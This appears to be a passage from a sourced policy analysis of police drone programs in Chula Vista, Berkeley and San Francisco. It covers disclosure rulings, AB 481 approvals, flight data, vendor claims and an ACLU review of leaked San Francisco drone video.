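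The law applied to drone video in Chula Vista differed from Stanley's rule on public video. Arturo Castañares, the publisher of a local newspaper, asked for the police department's drone video from March 2021. The city refused, arguing that all of it was exempt from disclosure as investigative records, and a trial court agreed. In December 2023, a California appeals court ruled in *Castañares v. Superior Court* that the exemption did not automatically cover video from every flight.

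The appeals court divided the video into three groups. Police could withhold video that belonged to an investigation file and video from flights to find out whether someone had broken the law. The exemption did not cover video from flights for simple factual inquiries, such as a report of a water leak or a stranded driver. The court sent the case back to the trial court to apply these distinctions, so the ruling did not release any video.

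The ruling rejected blanket secrecy, but its categories differ from Stanley's. He would release video that shows something the public needs to know about police conduct, even during an investigation. The court's test is whether police were investigating a possible crime, and the footage it leaves open to disclosure may be of little public importance. Other California rules cover video of police shootings, but for ordinary flights, a city that wanted Stanley's standard would have to adopt it as policy.

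### AB 481 and local approval

California already requires something close to Stanley's first rule. A 2021 state law, AB 481, classifies police drones as military equipment and requires elected officials to approve a public policy for them. Officials must also find that no reasonable alternative would achieve the same safety goal, according to the Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Regular Meeting Agenda Packet Supplemental No. 1* (2026). The law gives residents a chance to object, but the limits on flights depend on the policy each city approves.

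San Francisco police seem to have acquired drones before getting approval for them. *San Francisco Police Break State Law, Illegally Acquire Surveillance Drones* (2024), published by the Quaker advocacy group AFSC, reports that the department told a city supervisor that it had acquired six drones on May 1, 2024. The city's approved equipment policy did not include drones. Voters had passed a measure that gave police more freedom to try surveillance technology, but the privacy advocate Brian Hofer told San Francisco Attorney Magazine that the purchase still broke the state law AB 481 because approval came afterward.

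By 2026, it had become much harder to get these approvals without public attention. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes heated public debates as police sought to extend drone use from emergencies to everyday patrols. It names San Francisco, Berkeley, Santa Ana and Stockton among the cities where police were looking to drones as first responders. 48 Hills reports that San Francisco's police commission postponed a new drone policy until October 14 and told the department to answer community groups' concerns first.

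### Berkeley's proposal

Berkeley offers the closest comparison with Stanley's list. In *Public Safety Technology* (2026), Buddenhagen, the city manager, and Louis, the police chief, asked the council to approve a DFR program run on Flock Safety's equipment for up to $750,000 over three years. The table compares Stanley's rules with their proposal and with the draft policy that Maftah reviewed.

| Stanley's rule | Berkeley's proposal, early 2026 |
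|---|---|
| Council approval, with legal force | State law and two city ordinances require a council vote |
| Only the most serious emergencies | 13 listed uses; police also hoped to clear unfounded calls |
| Publication of every flight | Log and incident type online, usually within an hour; draft policy allows 14 days |
| Independent evaluation | Annual reports and civilian review, but no measures of success |
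| No recording en route | Camera points at the horizon until the drone arrives |
| Short retention | Deletion within 60 days unless the video is evidence |
| No AI analytics | No facial recognition, but one system links drones, plate readers and other cameras |
| Vendors bound by contract | City owns the data; Flock needs its written consent to disclose any, and faces penalties for breaches |

The proposal was strong on approval, publication and the vendor contract, but weaker on the purposes of flights and on analytics. A ban on facial recognition would still let police combine drone video with other records. Stanley considers the horizon rule a second-best compromise.

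The plan would also have paid for the technology by permanently cutting three police officer positions, which was supposed to save the city about $160,000 a year overall. But the cuts would have made the program hard to abandon if the results were poor, because the city would then have had neither the drones nor the officers.

Maftah recommended that the council reject the program as proposed. If the program went ahead anyway, she wanted a 12-month trial limited to violent crime, fires and search and rescue, with measures of success set by ordinance beforehand. In a draft letter, the Berkeley Police Accountability Board also asked for measures chosen in advance, including response times, officer injuries and false alarms. Stanley's advice to wait does not include such criteria for what a program would have to achieve.

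The board also asked that video be deleted after seven days unless it was evidence. It argued that police did not need a large archive, since they had said they wanted drones mainly to see events as they happened. It added that a contract cannot protect video from a valid federal warrant, but no one can obtain video that has been deleted. A city worried about immigration enforcement therefore has a strong reason to care more about how long video is kept than about its vendor's promises.

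After hearing 156 speakers on May 7, 2026, the council voted eight to one to amend the drone policies and not to go ahead with the full Flock agreement (Berkeley City Council, 2026). It separately voted five to four to send the drones and other new technology to competitive bidding. Brent Blackaby, who proposed the compromise, said he wanted more time to build public trust, according to The Berkeley Scanner's *Berkeley extends Flock camera contract; drones postponed* (2026).

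One amendment allows drones at mass gatherings only in response to active violent crime, when police have probable cause of a felony and someone faces an active threat of serious injury. This is stricter than Stanley's 2024 paper, which would let police fly beforehand if they had solid evidence that violence was coming.

Berkeley set rules for its DFR drones before buying any, as Stanley recommended. The council also told the city manager to gather figures on how much the police need them.

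## What flight records and leaked video show about the disputed points

People still disagree about what police drone flights are for, even where police already fly them. Adam Bry of Skydio claimed that police drone use is "narrow and precise" in a podcast from June 15, 2026, which The Verge transcribed in *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*. He compared the drone to a flying body camera that goes where police know there is an emergency, and contrasted it with camera systems that passively record a whole city.

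In his October 30 reply, Stanley cited patrols, flights over events, and gaps in the logs meant to explain each flight's purpose, according to The Dispute Index. The ACLU published the reply as "Police Promise That Drone Use Will be Narrow; Be Skeptical."

A goal Bry mentioned in the same interview makes "narrow" harder to accept. He thinks the world would be better off if an autonomous drone reached every 911 call within 15 or 20 seconds. Americans make about 300 million 911 calls a year by his count, so drones would fly more than 800,000 times a day. That is roughly 300 times the current number, if Axon's estimate is right. Even if each flight were as narrow as Bry says, together they would put police cameras over most neighborhoods.

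Stanley doubts that promises of restraint last, and Skydio's history gives him some support. In 2020 the company wrote that it would not put weapons on its drones. DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) points out that the pledge was still on Skydio's website when Bry told The Verge that such decisions belong to the military, which has tested grenade droppers on the company's drones. The pledge was not about police, but Bry similarly leaves each community to decide how to use police drones, so any limit on their purposes has to come from the city.

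### Calls, emergencies and flights with neither

Wired magazine's 2024 analysis of Chula Vista's records found that about one flight in ten matched no call. If that share held for all of the roughly 20,000 flights the department had made by then, about 2,000 had no matching call.

A flight with no matching 911 call could have explanations other than patrol. Chula Vista's officers can request a drone themselves, some flights may have been for training, and clerical errors could explain others. The logs don't give outsiders enough information to distinguish these flights from ones made without a good reason, a gap Stanley complains about.

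The other nine in ten flights partly support Bry. In the country's oldest program, whose policy forbids general patrol, most flights began because someone called the police. But Bry spoke of emergencies, and many calls are not emergencies. Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024), a summary of Wired's investigation, describes calls ranging from noise complaints to homicides. Chula Vista has since narrowed the kinds of calls that get a drone, so the mix may be more serious now.

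Other flights begin without a call. DroneXL's editor, Haye Kesteloo, watched New York police fly Skydio drones over the "No Kings" protests. By his account, the drones hovered above the crowds, came down only for fresh batteries and went straight back to the same spot. His account weakens the battery objection to Stanley's argument. Kesteloo is not a neutral witness, because he has often criticized Skydio's lobbying against its Chinese competitor DJI. But DroneXL generally supports police drones, and he describes what he saw in detail.

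New York's police also plan to fly drone patrols, and Beverly Hills was already flying them in 2023. These cases disprove Bry's claim as a general description of how police use drones, but they show little about DFR programs.

The records and video also don't show how common such flights are. According to the ACLU's March 2024 paper, about 1,400 of the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies had drones. Journalists and advocates have looked closely at only a few of those 1,400, and they tend to pick departments that fly a lot or have already caused controversy.

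### San Francisco's growth

San Francisco has the clearest record of a program growing quickly. The totals in the table come from Lipton and Hussain's (2026) *La EFF a la Policía de San Francisco*, the Spanish version of their September article for EFF. The periods differ in length, so the monthly rates are easier to compare than the totals.

| Period | Deployments | Months of flying | Deployments per month |
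|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 350 | 4 to 8 | 44 to 88 |
| January to August 2025 | over 1,100 | 8 | about 140 |
| January to May 2026 | over 3,500 | 5 | about 700 |

The flight rate for 2024 is uncertain because it is unclear when flights began. The department acquired its first six drones on May 1, which allows at most eight months of flying that year. In September 2026, Lipton and Hussain wrote that regular use had begun two years earlier, which would allow about four months. In early 2026, the police flew about five times as often as in 2025 and, with either starting date, at least eight times as often as in 2024.

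This growth could have happened without police using drones for more purposes, because a department that adds launch sites, pilots or hours can reach more of the same emergencies. Bry says drones launched from docks fly five to ten times as much as those an officer carries to the scene and flies by hand. A switch to docks could therefore account for the whole increase since 2025, even if police applied the same rules to every call.

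San Francisco's total also looks less unusual next to Chula Vista's. Chula Vista has flown about 230 missions a month since mid-2024. San Francisco has about three times as many residents and flies about three times as often, so the two cities now fly at nearly the same rate per person. San Francisco may have caught up with an established program, but that would not reassure Stanley because he was already worried about Chula Vista.

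To find out whether the program's purposes have widened, someone would have to sort each period's flights by reason. It would be mission creep if a larger share of flights went to minor complaints, or to no call at all, but not if only the total number of flights grew. The accuracy of the result would depend on the reasons officers entered in the log.

More flights affect privacy even if their purposes stay the same. With five times as many flights, the cameras pass over roughly five times as many homes and streets on the way to calls.

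### Do the flights help?

Bry claims that crime in San Francisco fell 30 percent and car thefts nearly 50 percent after police began using Skydio's docked drones, according to TBPN Digest's *Skydio CEO* (2026), a summary of a March interview.

These figures compare the city only with its own past, so they can't separate the effect of the drones from that of other changes. Crime was also falling in many American cities over this period, including places without such drones. San Francisco's police also had other new tools, because voters in March 2024 had given them more freedom to try surveillance technology.

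The timing does not fit well either. Bry gave the interview in early March 2026, so most of the drop he described must have come before the busiest months in the table. From January to August 2025, the drones flew four or five times a day. San Francisco records tens of thousands of crimes a year, so a 30 percent fall means thousands fewer. Four or five flights a day seem unlikely to have directly prevented that many crimes.

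The claim about car theft is more plausible. Drones are good at following cars, and a small number of people can commit a large share of the thefts, so a few well-timed arrests might prevent many thefts. Drones could also deter thieves who have heard about them. But no one could separate either effect from the other causes of a change in the citywide total.

A better test would compare similar places or similar calls. A city could install docks in some districts before others and see whether crime fell faster in the areas drones could reach. It could also choose at random which eligible calls get a drone, excluding calls where a delay might be fatal, and compare arrests, injuries, use of force and the number of officers sent. Chula Vista would be a good place to try this because it already records when drones arrive and which patrol dispatches they avoid.

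The published figures from Chula Vista and Skydio do not come from such a comparison. Maftah's San Francisco study compared types of crime, but its figures were too unstable to support a conclusion. There is good evidence that drones arrive sooner than patrol cars, but it is much less clear whether earlier arrival reduces crime or prevents shootings. A vendor's citywide figure is weak evidence on either question.

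### The San Francisco leak

Most evidence about police drones comes from the departments that fly them. But in 2026, two security researchers found drone video that San Francisco's police had unintentionally streamed onto the open internet. They captured 48 hours of it and gave it to Wired, which shared it with Stanley and asked for his comment. He watched more than three hours of the video and described it in an ACLU article that July.

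Stanley was first struck by how much ordinary life the cameras recorded as the drones crossed the city. Some videos clearly showed the insides of apartments, including people, furniture and a Persian carpet. Others showed private rooftops from above. Under San Francisco's policy, pilots are supposed to minimize this kind of incidental recording, but Stanley did not always see them trying.

All of the footage is from daytime flights. Stanley expects night flights to be more intrusive, because lit rooms are easier to see into from outside at night and the drones carry thermal cameras.

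Stanley had treated pointing the camera forward on the way to a call as a second-best compromise, but after seeing the apartment windows in the leaked videos, he wrote that the videos destroyed the argument for it. In a city of tall buildings, a camera aimed at the horizon from 200 feet up points straight at the upper floors. The rule may work better in a suburb of low houses, although a camera at that height can still record yards farther ahead.

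Many of the flights seemed to achieve nothing. A drone would take off, fly around an area, zoom in on various things and return to its dock. In a few cases it hovered for a while where officers had already arrived, then left. Some of these were training flights. Stanley accepts that finding an empty scene can be useful, because it may save officers a trip, but he was surprised by how often there was nothing to see.

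In the flight Stanley remembered best, a drone followed two men driving around the city with no obvious destination. Their car pulled halfway into a driveway and waited for about a minute. The drone zoomed in through the open sunroof until the passenger's lap and phone screen were clearly visible. Stanley himself began to find the men's movements suspicious and wonder what they had done. Then the driver parked, opened the trunk and took out a basketball. The men walked to the courts, and the drone flew back.

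Police logged the reason for this flight as "investigation by plainclothes (Suspicious person in a vehicle)." That matches the video, but the entry does not include what made the person suspicious. Plainclothes officers may have had information that Stanley lacked. If they did not, police used the drone to follow two men looking for a parking space.

In another log entry, police categorized a flight as "Criminal Investigation" but listed its purpose as "Check on Well-Being." Stanley thought the mismatch suggested that officers were filling in the log carelessly, as a formality, though both labels could be accurate, since a welfare check can turn into a criminal case. He had seen similar entries from other departments.

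The leaked video can support only limited conclusions:

- It comes from one department over a short period, and Stanley is a critic of these programs who did not set out to count flights of each type.
- He had the video and the logs, but not the 911 calls or the officers' radio traffic, so he could not tell when a picture from the air had helped someone on the ground.
- His article calls the material both 48 hours of video and a "48-hour snapshot of flights." If the first is right, he watched about 6 percent of it. If the researchers recorded over a period of 48 hours, he may have seen every flight they captured.

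These limits matter most for judging usefulness, because an uneventful video can come from a helpful flight. They matter much less for privacy, because the cameras recorded the insides of those apartments whether or not the flights were typical.

Stanley suggests that criminologists with no stake in the result follow drone operations from the first call to the end of the flight, then publish the percentage of flights that proved useful. He would prefer that staff of an independent police oversight body do this regularly. Such a study would supply the calls and radio traffic that he lacked. It would not show whether the drones were necessary, because a patrol car might have done just as well on some of the useful flights. To find that out, the evaluators would also need to study similar calls that got no drone.

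### Logs, dashboards and votes

Bry relies on public flight records and approval by elected officials as safeguards. Skydio sells a Transparency Dashboard that helps a department publish where each drone went, what it was responding to and what area its camera covered. The video stays private. Skydio added the camera's coverage to the dashboard after a woman worried that police had used a drone to look at her on her own property. Bry says they had not, and that she can now check for herself.

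This is more than many departments publish, and it answers her question well if the data are accurate. When his interviewer asked how a resident could verify data that come from the company and the police, Bry said there was no perfect answer. He offered no independent check, but pointed to elected sheriffs and to police chiefs who have to explain themselves on the evening news.

Most people would have seen nothing wrong with the basketball flight from a dashboard alone. The map would have shown the drone following a car, and the log would have given "suspicious person" as the reason. Stanley could question the flight only because he saw leaked video of it. Police do not normally release such footage.

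The problems with San Francisco's records go beyond the flights Stanley watched. Bultman reported in the San Francisco Public Press in November 2026 that the city's flight records contained vague entries and missing data (*Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns*). These flaws make it harder to tell whether flights increased because police were using drones for new purposes. They also support Stanley's view that a purpose log is better than nothing but provides very weak oversight, since the officers under review write the entries.

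The leak was also a security failure. Stanley took it as a reminder to collect and keep less data, because any collected data can leak. The Chula Vista Police Department keeps ordinary drone video for up to a year, compared with 60 days in Berkeley's proposal. But if the researchers captured San Francisco's video as the drones streamed it, deleting recordings sooner would not have prevented the leak. Recording less on the way to calls would not have helped either, because a live stream exposes whatever is in the camera's view. In that case, only better security or fewer flights would have protected the people in those apartments.

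Bry's second safeguard, city council approval, has a mixed record. He told The Verge that councils have to approve all of Skydio's contracts with police. In Berkeley, a council vote stopped a purchase, though the vendor was Flock Safety. In San Francisco, the police acquired drones before the city's equipment policy covered them. A council can also approve a contract without deciding which flights it will allow. DroneXL notes that none of these procedures kept drones from hovering over New York's protesters.

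San Francisco has been moving toward looser drone rules as the number of flights rises. In June, a city technology committee reviewed a policy that would relax restrictions on the city's drones (Bultman, 2026, *Proposed SF Drone Policy Threatens Privacy, Advocates Warn*). The police department's own draft then went to the police commission, the department's civilian oversight body. Lipton and Hussain warned that the draft could allow general surveillance of the city with few safeguards.

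The commission advanced the new policy in October by five votes to one, despite protests (Solinsky Duryea, 2026, *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*). The policy still needed approval from the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature. The supervisors could require better flight records as a condition of approval, which would let them see what the drones are doing before they allow more.
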